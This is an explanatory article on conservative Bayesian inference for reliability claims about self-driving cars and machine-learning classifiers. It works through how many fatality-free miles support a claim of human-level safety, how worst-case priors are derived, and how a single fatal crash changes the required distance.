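# Conservative Bayesian reliability claims for autonomous vehicles and machine-learning classifiers

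## What does a reliability claim for a self-driving car or a classifier say?

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a statistical method for assessing how rarely a system fails. The assessor supplies a limited belief about the system, held before testing, and a test record, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with both. Reliability researchers developed it for conventional safety-critical equipment such as nuclear protection systems, where the tests that count contain no failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) adapted it to self-driving cars, which sometimes crash, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Researchers have also applied it to classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to inputs, such as "pedestrian" to a camera image.

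A reliability claim is a bound on a probability, with a stated level of confidence. An assessor might, for example, have 95% confidence that fewer than 1.09 miles in every 100 million involve a death. The claim's meaning depends on the unit, the conditions of use and which of two quite different ideas of confidence the assessor is using.

### Miles, demands and inputs

For a car, the usual measure is the failure probability per mile, the chance that a mile of driving includes the event of interest. The papers write it *pfm* when the event is a fatality. Miles don't apply to a protection system that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as one that shuts down a reactor, so engineers use the failure probability per demand, the chance that the system fails the next time it is needed. For a classifier, the measure is the misclassification probability, the chance that it errs on its next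 operational input.

The choice of event matters as much as the choice of unit. *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock's study for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, took its benchmarks for human drivers from 2013 United States data. There were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Reported crashes were about 170 times as common as deaths, so a claim about crashes needs far less driving to support it than a claim about deaths.

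All of these probabilities also depend on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the situations or inputs the system meets in use. Suppose a classifier errs on 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night images. If a tenth of its inputs come at night, its misclassification probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.6%. If half of them do, the probability is about 2.6%, even though the classifier is the same. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) base their assessment on the same weighted sum in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how the classifier behaves in each, and weight the cells by the operational profile.

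Human driving shows the same dependence. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts the death rate at 0.57 per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.59 in New Mexico. Differences in drivers and vehicles, as well as roads, contribute to the gap. "As safe as a human driver" is therefore a bound almost three times as strict in Massachusetts as in New Mexico.

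### The Bernoulli model

An assessor needs a model of how failures arise to turn a test record into a probability. The simplest is the Bernoulli model, in which every mile has the same failure probability *x* and the outcome of one mile doesn't affect the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − *x*)ⁿ. The same formula applies to demands, and to a classifier's inputs, provided the inputs arrive independently from one unchanging operational profile.

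Modelling a car as a coin with a fixed bias assumes that the car's software and the mix of weather and traffic it drives in stay the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which extends the 2019 work, states that the constant-rate model describes a finalised version of the vehicle in unchanging conditions. Manufacturers, however, update the software during testing, and *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence gathered before it.

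Zhao and colleagues partly defend treating the failure probability as constant. Many designs include a safety monitor, a simpler subsystem that can stop the car or override the main driving system. If the monitor catches nearly all dangerous errors, the failure probability of the whole car may stay roughly steady while the learned part keeps changing. They call this a first approximation, because a retrained driving system makes different errors, and the monitor may catch fewer of them. Weather and traffic can also make neighbouring miles similar, which makes the assumption of independence less accurate.

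### Where 275 million miles comes from

Kalra and Paddock asked how far a car would have to drive without a single death to show that it was at least as safe as a human driver. The 32,719 road deaths of 2013 gave them the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Call this *p*, the claimed bound. A car whose true failure probability per mile was exactly *p* would complete *n* miles without a death with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and a worse car would do so less often. The assessor wants a distance at which such luck would be rare, say 5%:

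$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles.}$$

Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the distance required for 95% confidence is about three divided by the bound. The distance falls to about 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, and rises to about 420 million at 99%. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They regarded the figure as a lower limit because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

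The benchmark counts deaths, while the Bernoulli model counts miles in which at least one death occurs. One crash can kill several people, so the human probability of a fatal mile is somewhat below 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and the required distance is somewhat above 275 million miles. A larger caveat is that the 2013 rate is a historical baseline, which the later literature keeps mainly so that its results stay comparable. NHTSA's yearly figures rose to 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and fell to an estimated 1.10 in 2025. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives 1.02, against 1.05 in the same months of 2025. The required distance grows as the human rate falls, from 217 million miles at the 2021 rate to 294 million at the 2026 rate.

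Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND distance. This does not complete the RAND demonstration, which requires that there be no deaths and that the car not change along the way. Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, and its percentages imply about three crashes that caused either, against about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Its human benchmarks also exclude freeways and are weighted toward the areas where its cars drive most, so they cover a different operational profile from the national death rate.

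### Two meanings of confidence

The 95% in the RAND calculation is a classical confidence level. It means that if the car were worse than the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not give the probability that the car is worse than the bound. Kalra and Paddock note in a footnote that once the data have been collected, the interval either contains the true rate or does not.

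Someone deciding whether to let the car on the road usually wants to know how probable it is that the car meets the bound, given everything known about it. Bayesian inference gives a way to calculate this. It describes the uncertainty about the failure probability with a probability distribution. The prior is that distribution before the test. The likelihood is the probability of the observed record for each possible value of the failure probability. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the distribution after the test.

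Suppose an assessor is sure that a device fails on either 1 in 1,000 demands or 1 in 100, and considers the two rates equally likely. The device then handles 300 demands without failing.

- If the failure probability is 1 in 1,000, the likelihood of that record is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.741.
- If it is 1 in 100, the likelihood is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049.

The prior gives each possibility a weight of 0.5, so the posterior probability of the better value is 0.741 / (0.741 + 0.049), or about 94%. An assessor who began with 10% belief in the better value would end at 63%, and one who began with 90% would end above 99%. The classical calculation does not use prior beliefs, so it gives all three assessors 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 100, because a device with that failure probability would pass the test about 5% of the time.

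With a continuous range of possible values the sum becomes an integral. Write *X* for the unknown failure probability per mile and *F* for its prior distribution. After *n* failure-free miles, the posterior confidence in the claimed bound *p* is

$$\Pr(X \le p \mid n \text{ failure-free miles}) = \frac{\int_0^p (1-x)^n\,dF(x)}{\int_0^1 (1-x)^n\,dF(x)}.$$

The numerator is the total of prior times likelihood over the values of *x* that satisfy the claim, and the denominator is the same total over all values of *x*. If the record contains *k* failures, the likelihood is *x*ᵏ(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ instead of (1 − *x*)ⁿ.

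### Priors that look neutral

The formula needs a complete prior: a probability for every range of values from 0 to 1. Assessors without one often take a standard distribution that seems to favour nothing. The uniform prior spreads belief evenly over all values of *x*. The Jeffreys prior, which some regulatory guidance suggests, follows a mathematical rule whose result does not depend on the scale used to express the unknown quantity, and it puts more belief near 0 and near 1. Zhao and colleagues compare both with the RAND result. A third candidate, added here for illustration, spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁵ to 1, so that a rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ is as likely as one between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The formula gives these results for the 2013 human death rate:

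| Prior | Belief before testing that the car meets the bound | Fatality-free miles for 95% posterior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 1 in 92 million | 275 million |
| Jeffreys | about 1 in 15,000 | 176 million |
| Even over orders of magnitude | about 47% | 30 million |

Each of these has some title to be called neutral, and the longest distance is nine times the shortest.

The uniform prior reproduces the RAND figure almost exactly. Its posterior confidence after *n* miles without a fatality is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹, so it requires one mile fewer than the classical calculation. The classical 95% can therefore be read as a probability about the car, but only by an assessor who expected, before the test, a fatality in about every other mile. No company or regulator would allow such a car on a public road.

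A pessimistic prior does not guarantee a cautious conclusion. The uniform prior puts nearly all its weight on extremely dangerous cars, and a thousand miles without a fatality are enough to rule out any car that kills on one mile in a hundred. It puts very little weight on cars only slightly worse than the bound, which are hard to rule out. An assessor who seriously suspected that the car was one of these would need more than 275 million miles.

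The prior matters so much because a failure-free record hardly distinguishes between very small failure probabilities. After 275 million miles without a failure, a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per mile has a likelihood of about 0.97, and one of 10⁻¹² has a likelihood of nearly 1. The posterior therefore divides belief among such small values much as the prior did. The prior matters less once failures occur. With no deaths in the record, the uniform prior requires 56% more miles than the Jeffreys prior. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, the gap is about 21% with one death and about 1% with 43. At 43 deaths the data largely outweigh the prior, but nobody wants to wait for that many deaths to learn which prior was reasonable.

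### Why assessors cannot simply look inside

For conventional software, much of the belief held before testing comes from design work, in which engineers write down what the program must do and check that it does it. This source of belief is weaker for learned components. Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for perception, the part of the car that turns sensor data into a picture of the road. First, developers use machine learning there because nobody has a short, explicit statement of which output should follow from which input, so there is no clear specification to check against. Second, the verification tools of 2021 could not handle the size and non-linear structure of deep neural networks. Better tools could solve the second problem without solving the first. Zhao and colleagues conclude that machine learning makes operational testing, in simulation or on the road, more important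 than it was for older systems.

So assessors rely on the test record in exactly the cases where, if all goes well, it contains no failures and the prior determines much of the answer. They can usually defend only a partial prior belief. For example, an engineer who has seen similar quality practices on similar projects might be 80% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. She has not specified how that 80% is divided between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2 million, or whether the other 20% lies just above 1 in 1,000 or far above it. Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with her belief, and they can lead to very different posterior confidence from the same miles. Choosing one because its algebra is convenient adds beliefs that she never expressed and may have no evidence for.

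## How does conservative Bayesian inference turn failure-free miles into a bound?

Infinitely many priors fit a partial belief, so conservative Bayesian inference searches all of them for the least favourable answer. If even that answer is good enough, the assessor doesn't need to specify her full prior. For a record without failures, the least favourable prior is very simple and leads to a one-line formula for the distance.

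### The reactor behind the method

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed the method for conventional safety software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Their motivating case was Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor that went through licensing in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the wider plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware backup justified a stronger reliability claim, and regulators accepted the system on that basis. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to use as the true value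 in calculations for the whole plant. Bishop and colleagues asked whether such an argument can ever be valid.

The expert states only one belief: with confidence 1 − *x*, the failure probability per demand is at most *y*. The aim is to find the expected failure probability, which is the average of the possible values weighted by how strongly the expert believes in each. This average is also the expert's probability that the next demand will fail, so it is the natural figure to use in a larger safety calculation.

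Before any testing, the worst prior assigns probability 1 − *x*, the expert's confidence, to a failure probability of exactly *y*, and the remaining doubt *x* to certain failure. The expected failure probability is then *x* + *y* − *xy*, so a doubt of 1 in 1,000 raises it as much as a believed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 does. To support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, an expert who believes the true figure is no higher than 1 in 10,000 must be 99.91% sure of that belief. Bishop and colleagues thought this too demanding to be of practical use.

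Even a short failure-free test lowers the worst-case expected failure probability, because a system that always fails would fail on the first demand. If an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, the worst-case expected value is 0.0105 before testing, about 0.0012 after five failure-free demands and 0.00057 after 50. Further failure-free demands bring it closer to 0.0005 but never below, because the expert has not said how the 99% is spread between 0 and 0.0005, and the worst prior puts all of it at 0.0005.

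### Robust and conservative analysis

Statisticians already studied such problems under the name robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The analyst chooses a class of priors and calculates the range of posterior answers that the class allows. One common class, described in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, starts from a complete base prior and lets other distributions replace a stated share of it. Conservative Bayesian inference usually starts from only the probabilities that the assessor attaches to a few intervals, without a base prior.

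Robust and conservative Bayesian analysis use much the same mathematics for different purposes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that a robust analyst looks at the gap between the highest and lowest answers. If the gap is small, ignorance about the prior does little harm. A conservative assessor checks only whether the least favourable answer is acceptable, however large the gap. The paper describes this as a special case of a maximin decision rule, in which the decision-maker chooses between accepting and rejecting the system according to the worst outcome that the allowed priors permit.

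### What the assessor of a car has to state

In their version for cars, Zhao and colleagues replaced the expected failure probability with posterior confidence in a claimed bound, so that they could compare their results with RAND's 275 million miles. With *X* for the unknown failure probability per mile, the partial prior belief is

$$\Pr(X\le\varepsilon)=\theta,\qquad \Pr(X\ge p_l)=1.$$

Here *ε* is the developers' engineering goal. Zhao and colleagues cite proposals to make autonomous vehicles two or three orders of magnitude safer than human drivers. The prior confidence *θ* is the assessor's probability, before road testing, that the developers have reached the goal. It might come from simulation or checks on a safety monitor, and it would have to be high enough to justify putting the car on public roads.

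The floor *p*_l is the smallest failure probability the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set it at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre or an engine can fail on a highway even if the software is perfect. They keep the goal above the floor because no track record of verification, however long, could distinguish a design with no faults from one whose faults almost never cause a failure. The floor affects the answer only once the record includes a fatality.

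This belief only weakly constrains the assessor's confidence in the claim itself. Suppose *θ* is 10% and the claim is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The other 90% of the assessor's probability could all lie between the goal and the human rate, in which case she is already certain of the claim, or all above the human rate, in which case her confidence in it is 10%. Because her stated belief allows both, a conservative assessment starts from 10%.

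### Why the worst prior has two points

If a vehicle's probability of failure per mile is *x*, the likelihood of *n* failure-free miles is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. The claimed bound *p* on this probability is looser than the goal *ε*, so *p* > *ε*. Zhao and colleagues start with any prior that fits the belief and change it in stages to make it less favorable to the claim.

They first divide the prior at the goal and at the bound. The part up to *ε* has total probability *θ*. Call the probability between *ε* and *p* *β*, which leaves 1 − *θ* − *β* above *p*. Within each part, the prior gives the likelihood some average value. That average lies between the smallest and largest likelihoods in the interval, and the likelihood varies continuously, so at least one point of the interval has exactly the average likelihood. Moving all the probability in the interval to that point changes nothing in the posterior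 confidence. Call the three points *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and write *L* for the likelihood:

$$\Pr(X\le p\mid n)=\frac{\theta L(x_1)+\beta L(x_2)}{\theta L(x_1)+\beta L(x_2)+(1-\theta-\beta)L(x_3)}.$$

So every allowed prior, however complicated, gives the same answer as some prior with three points.

The next stage removes the middle point. Probability between the goal and the bound counts in favour of the claim, but nothing in the assessor's statement commits her to having any there. Shifting it above the bound takes support away from the claim and adds to the case against it, so the confidence always falls. The worst value of *β* is 0, and the confidence becomes

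$$\Pr(X\le p\mid n)=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-\theta}{\theta}\cdot\dfrac{L(x_3)}{L(x_1)}}.$$

The confidence is lowest when the favourable point *x*₁ has the smallest possible likelihood and the unfavourable point *x*₃ has the largest. A clean record is less likely the worse the car is, so the worst case puts *x*₁ at its largest allowed value, *ε*, and *x*₃ at its smallest, *p*. The car then either just meets its goal or just misses the bound.

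A car at exactly *p* would satisfy the claim, so the prior probability that the claim is false has to be placed slightly above *p*. The worst case is therefore a limit that allowed priors can approach as closely as one likes, which Salako and Muhammad note is common for worst-case priors. They also prove that, for any number of intervals, an arbitrary prior can be reduced to one point per interval when finding the worst case. An assessor who states more beliefs therefore gets a worst-case prior with more points. As the intervals become finer, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference with a complete prior.

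An obvious objection to this prior is that no engineer thinks a car must be either exactly 100 times safer than a human driver or slightly more dangerous than one. Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are the stated constraints, and that the two-point prior is just one prior consistent with them, chosen for caution. If she finds it absurd, she must know something she has left out, and she can add it as a constraint.

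One extra belief can greatly reduce the miles required. Suppose an assessor has 90% prior confidence that a car meets a goal of one-hundredth the human fatality rate, and she wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. With only the original belief, she needs 69 million fatality-free miles, by the next formula. Suppose she also assigns half of her remaining doubt to the car being at least ten times as deadly as human drivers. The worst prior then puts 5% probability just above the human rate and 5% at ten times that rate. Fatality-free miles quickly make the higher rate improbable, so the required distance falls to about 19 million.

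### From two points to miles

With only two possible values left, Bayes' rule takes its simplest form. The odds after the test are the odds before it, multiplied by how much better the goal explains the record than the bound does:

$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}\right)^n.$$

Solving for *n* gives the distance required for posterior confidence *c*. Because both failure probabilities are tiny, a simple difference replaces the logarithm in the denominator:

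$$n=\frac{\ln\dfrac{c(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\theta}}{\ln\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}}\approx\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\theta}.$$

The logarithm measures how far the odds have to move, and *p* − *ε* measures how far each mile moves them.

In their main example, Zhao and colleagues use the 2013 death rate for human drivers as the bound, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The engineering goal is 100 times lower, at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference is 1.0791 × 10⁻⁸, so the odds double with every 64 million failure-free miles. The 95% confidence target corresponds to odds of 19 to 1.

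An assessor with 90% prior confidence starts at 9 to 1. Her odds have to grow by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.11, whose natural logarithm is 0.747. Dividing by 1.0791 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles. An assessor with 10% prior confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues publish both figures. Applying the formula to some other starting points, and to a target of 99%, gives the following distances:

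| Prior confidence in the goal | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence | Fatality-free miles for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 153 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 222 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 426 million |
| 10% | 476 million | 629 million |
| 1% | 699 million | 852 million |

At 50% prior confidence, the distance almost equals RAND's 275 million miles. An assessor who starts with even odds needs a record that is 19 times as likely for a car at the goal as for a car at the bound. The RAND calculation requires a record that a car at the bound would achieve one time in 20. A car at the goal would achieve it nearly every time, which makes the record almost 20 times as likely at the goal. An assessor whose prior confidence is below about 49% needs more miles than RAND's figure, and one who starts above that needs fewer.

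Reducing the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million would let Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, finish in a little over three years instead of 12.5. The reduction comes from the assessor's prior confidence, not from more information in each mile. She began with at least 90% confidence that the car met the human benchmark, because any car that meets the goal also meets the looser bound. The driving raised the worst-case figure from 90% to 95%, which halved her doubt. Zhao and colleagues warn that different decision criteria can give different results from the same data.

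### A claim within reach

Fatalities are so rare that even the shorter distances are dauntingly long. Zhao and colleagues also work through an example with much looser requirements, such as an industrial or agricultural vehicle in a restricted area. The engineering goal is a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per mile, and the claimed bound is 10⁻³. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, the formula gives 830 failure-free miles for 95% posterior confidence in the bound. The classical calculation requires about 3,000 miles, which is 3.6 times as many, although the paper's text puts the ratio at two to three. With 10% prior confidence, the conservative distance rises to about 5,700 miles.

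One vehicle could cover any of these distances. The calculation is nearly the same as for fatalities, and the distances differ almost entirely because a bound 100,000 times looser needs about 100,000 times fewer miles.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) reproduced the example in safety-argument templates that the consultancy Adelard wrote for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. They concluded that high prior confidence could reduce the testing an autonomous vehicle needs to a feasible amount, but that frequent software updates could make even that amount unachievable.

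### How the answer depends on the prior confidence and the goal

Because *θ* enters through a logarithm, large disagreements about it change the required mileage fairly little. In the fatality example, each tenfold cut in the prior odds adds 213 million miles, whatever odds the assessor starts with. An assessor who gives the goal a one-in-a-million chance needs 1.55 billion miles, a little over three times as many as one who gives it a one-in-ten chance.

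At the optimistic end, though, the same logarithm means that a small change in prior confidence greatly changes the driving required. Raising prior confidence from 90% to 95% cuts the requirement from 69 million miles to zero. The formula gives zero whenever prior confidence equals the target, and a negative number when it exceeds the target. An assessor who is 96% sure before testing that the vehicle meets the goal therefore needs no road miles to be 95% sure that it meets the human benchmark. The algebra is correct, but a regulator who received such a claim would rightly ignore the road test and ask how the assessor arrived at 96%.

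At the other extreme, *θ* = 0 supports no claim, because prior odds of zero stay zero whatever they are multiplied by. The assessor has in effect declared that the car has missed its goal, and the worst prior puts all its probability just above the bound. The classical calculation would still give her 95% confidence after 275 million failure-free miles.

Making the goal stricter than ten times safer than human driving reduces the required miles only slightly. With prior confidence at 90% and the human rate as the bound, a goal ten times safer requires 76 million miles, one 100 times safer requires 69 million, and one 1,000 times safer lowers that by less than a million. Once the goal is far below the bound, a car that meets it almost never has a fatal crash during the test, so a stricter goal hardly changes what we can conclude from the record.

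A developer might therefore do better with strong evidence for a modest safety goal than with weaker evidence for an ambitious one. The formula requires 137 million miles given 90% confidence that the car is twice as safe as a human driver, but 273 million given 50% confidence that it is 100 times as safe. However, a modest goal limits how strong the final claim can be.

### Claims close to the goal

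As the claimed bound approaches the engineering goal, *p* − *ε* shrinks toward zero and the required distance grows without limit. The next table varies the bound while holding the goal at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the prior confidence at 90%. The last column gives the classical distance for each bound.

| Claimed bound | Conservative Bayesian miles for 95% confidence | Classical miles for 95% confidence |
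|---|---|---|
| 100 times the goal (the human rate) | 69 million | 275 million |
| 10 times the goal | 762 million | 2.7 billion |
| 2 times the goal | 6.9 billion | 13.7 billion |
| 1.1 times the goal | 69 billion | 25 billion |
| 1.01 times the goal | 686 billion | 27 billion |
| The goal itself | No distance is enough | 27 billion |

The conservative distance exceeds the classical one once the bound comes down to about a third above the goal. Zhao and colleagues observe that this happens at every confidence level when the bound is close enough to the goal. The worst-case prior then contains two almost identical cars, one just acceptable and one just unacceptable, and telling them apart takes an enormous number of miles.

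When the bound equals the goal, the two cars have the same likelihood, so the worst-case confidence stays at *θ* whatever the mileage. For a bound stricter than the goal, the worst-case confidence is zero. The assessor has said that *X* is at most *ε* with confidence *θ*, but not that any of this probability lies below the stricter bound. The worst prior puts all of it between that bound and *ε*, where it counts against the claim. The prior probability below the stricter bound is then zero, and failure-free miles cannot raise it.

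An assessor may well find this too harsh. A car that drove a trillion miles without killing anyone would persuade most people that it had beaten its goal. Bishop and colleagues faced the same objection to their own limit at *y*. They thought a real expert who saw a long enough run of successes would come to believe in values below *y*, so they had the expert state a further belief about whether the system has no faults at all. If the expert gives this some probability, a clean record steadily increases it, because a perfect system is the most likely to produce such a record.

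Their tables show how much a belief in perfection can lower the worst-case expected failure probability. For the expert with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, the worst-case expected value after 1,000 failure-free demands is 0.000504. It falls to 0.000423 if 10 percentage points of the 99% are a belief in perfection, and to 0.000032 if 90 points are.

The vehicle version rules out perfection by setting a floor, but a second belief about a smaller failure probability has the same effect. If the assessor from the fatality example also had 50% confidence that the car is 10,000 times safer than a human driver, she could support a bound of half the original goal after roughly 50 billion miles. The barrier at *ε* therefore results from stating only one belief. Even without that barrier, the mileage needed for fatalities would be out of reach.

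### The price of saying little

Salako and Muhammad measured what is lost by using partial beliefs instead of a complete prior that satisfies them. They took the uniform prior for a piece of software's probability of failure per demand and kept only the probabilities it gives to three ranges: up to one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Their target was a probability of about 99% that the software would handle its next 46 demands without a failure.

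An assessor with the full uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands, while one who relies only on the three facts needs 46,861. The two agree on every probability the second assessor has stated, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within the intervals. Whether the extra tests are wasteful depends on whether anyone has grounds for that spread.

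Lowering a boundary can either reduce or raise the required number of demands. When Salako and Muhammad moved the boundary at one in 10,000 down to one in 50,000, the requirement fell to about 39,300 demands. When they moved it to one in 100,000, the requirement rose to about 40,400. A belief about a smaller failure probability is not automatically stronger, because moving a boundary also changes the probabilities on either side of it.

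### Worst for one question only

Zhao and colleagues devote a section to the mistake of reusing a worst-case prior derived for one quantity to assess another. Even with the same partial belief and record, the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound generally differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure probability. If an assessor uses one in place of the other, any resulting error is optimistic, because by definition no allowed prior gives a worse answer than the correct worst-case prior.

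The worst place for the doubt differs between the two questions. Confidence in a bound is lowest when the doubt sits just above *p*, because any value above *p* breaks the bound and failure-free miles are slowest to rule out the values closest to it. For the expected failure probability, the worst place is further out, because a worse car adds more to the average, up to the point where the record makes such a car too unlikely to matter. Following Bishop and colleagues, the worst prior for the expected value puts probability *θ* at *ε* and the rest at a point *q* that depends on the mileage. When the goal is very strict, *q* is a little more than 1/*n*.

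Zhao and colleagues plot the errors from using the worst-case prior for one measure to calculate another. The prior that is worst for the expected value gives too much confidence in a bound, and the prior that is worst for confidence gives too low an expected failure probability. The curves for the right and wrong priors meet only at the mileage where *q* equals *p*.

The fatality example with 90% prior confidence shows how large the errors can be. After 100 fatality-free miles, *q* is about one in 100. Those miles are fairly strong evidence against a fatality rate that high, so the misused prior gives about 96% confidence that the car meets the human benchmark. The correct worst-case figure is still 90%. An assessor who made this mistake would declare the 95% target met after 100 miles instead of 69 million. Beyond about 96 million miles, *q* falls below the human rate, so both points of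 the misused prior satisfy the claim and the calculated confidence is 100%.

In the other direction, after 10 million fatality-free miles, the prior that is worst for confidence gives an expected failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per mile. The correct worst case is 4.0 × 10⁻⁹, almost four times as high.

The required mileage also depends heavily on which measure the assessor uses. The worst-case expected failure probability drops below the human rate after about 3.6 million fatality-free miles, while 95% confidence that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate requires 69 million. The expected value is relevant to forecasting deaths over a fleet's future mileage, but an assessor who wants to be fairly sure that the car is no worse than a human driver needs the confidence figure.

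Bishop and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2011. An engineer cannot find the probability of surviving the next *m* demands by subtracting the worst-case expected failure probability from 1 and raising the result to the power *m*, because that probability needs its own worst-case prior. Salako and Muhammad supplied this prior in 2025, in the work that produced the figure of 46,861 demands. They describe the method's conservatism as relative because it depends on the claim, the failure model, the beliefs and the observations.

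A worst case that depends on the observations may be a problem. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, trace a serious weakness of classical robust analysis to the analyst finding the worst prior after seeing the data. Some priors in the class may make those data almost impossible, and the range of posterior answers can then become too wide to be informative.

This problem mostly does not affect confidence drawn from a failure-free record. The worst prior has the same two points, *ε* and *p*, at every mileage, so the assessor could write it down before the test. The partial belief also ensures that a clean record is not very improbable under any allowed prior. With 90% prior confidence, every allowed prior gives 69 million fatality-free miles a probability of at least 0.89. A death in the record removes that guarantee, because the belief also allows priors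 that place all of *θ* at the floor, where a fatal mile is almost impossible.

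## What happens to the claim after a fatal crash?

The 69 million miles in the fatality example apply only if nobody dies. One death raises that distance enormously and makes it depend on the assessor's floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, which did not matter when there were no deaths.

### Where the two points go

Zhao and colleagues proved their result for any number of failures. The worst-case prior still has two points, with probability *θ* at *x*₁, which is no higher than the goal *ε*, and the rest at *x*₃, which is above the claimed bound *p*. Only the likelihood changes, becoming *x*ᵏ(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for *k* fatal miles among *n*.

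Plotted against *x*, this rises from zero to a peak at the observed rate *k*/*n*, then falls. A car with a much lower rate would rarely have so many deaths, and one with a much higher rate would usually have more.

The unfavourable point goes at the rate above *p* that makes the record most likely. This is just above *p* if the observed rate is below *p*, and the observed rate itself if that is higher than *p*. The favourable point goes at the rate between the floor *p*_l and the goal that makes the record least likely. Because the likelihood curve has a single peak, this rate is always at one end of that range.

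With one death, a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a bound of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ (the 2013 human rate) and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, the points sit as follows:

| Total miles, with one death | Favourable point | Unfavourable point |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 92 million | Floor | Observed rate |
| 92 million to 106 billion | Floor | Claimed bound |
| Above 106 billion | Goal | Claimed bound |

Waymo's whole driverless record is about 1/390 of 106 billion miles, so for any existing fleet the favourable point is at the floor.

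After a fatal crash, assuming a safer car makes the conclusion worse. The assessor has said that the car probably meets its goal, but not by how much it might beat it, so her belief allows every car that meets the goal to be nearly perfect. A nearly perfect car almost never kills anyone, so a death is very strong evidence that this car is not one of them. If the death comes at the end of the 69 million miles, her worst-case confidence in human parity drops from 95% to less than two in a million.

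### The price of one death

Solving for the distance gives the earlier formula with one extra term:

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-x_1}\left[\ln\frac{c(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\theta}+k\ln\frac{p}{x_1}\right].$$

With 90% prior confidence and a 95% target, the first logarithm is 0.747, as before. The second is the logarithm of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ divided by 10⁻¹⁵, which is 16.2. Their sum divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is 1.56 billion miles, about 22 times the failure-free distance. Using the human rate for the first half of 2026, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, changes the results little. If the goal stays at one-hundredth of the human rate, the failure-free distance becomes 74 million miles and the distance after a fatal crash becomes 1.66 billion miles.

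Most of the increase comes from the floor. The next table repeats the calculation at the 2013 human rate with other floors.

| Floor | Miles for human parity after one death |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.19 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.56 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 922 million |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 711 million |
| The goal itself, 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 496 million |

Each tenfold cut in the floor adds about 211 million miles to the distance required. With a floor of zero, no distance is enough, because the belief is then consistent with every car that meets the goal being perfect, and a perfect car cannot have killed anyone. A belief in perfection therefore helps an assessor only until the first death.

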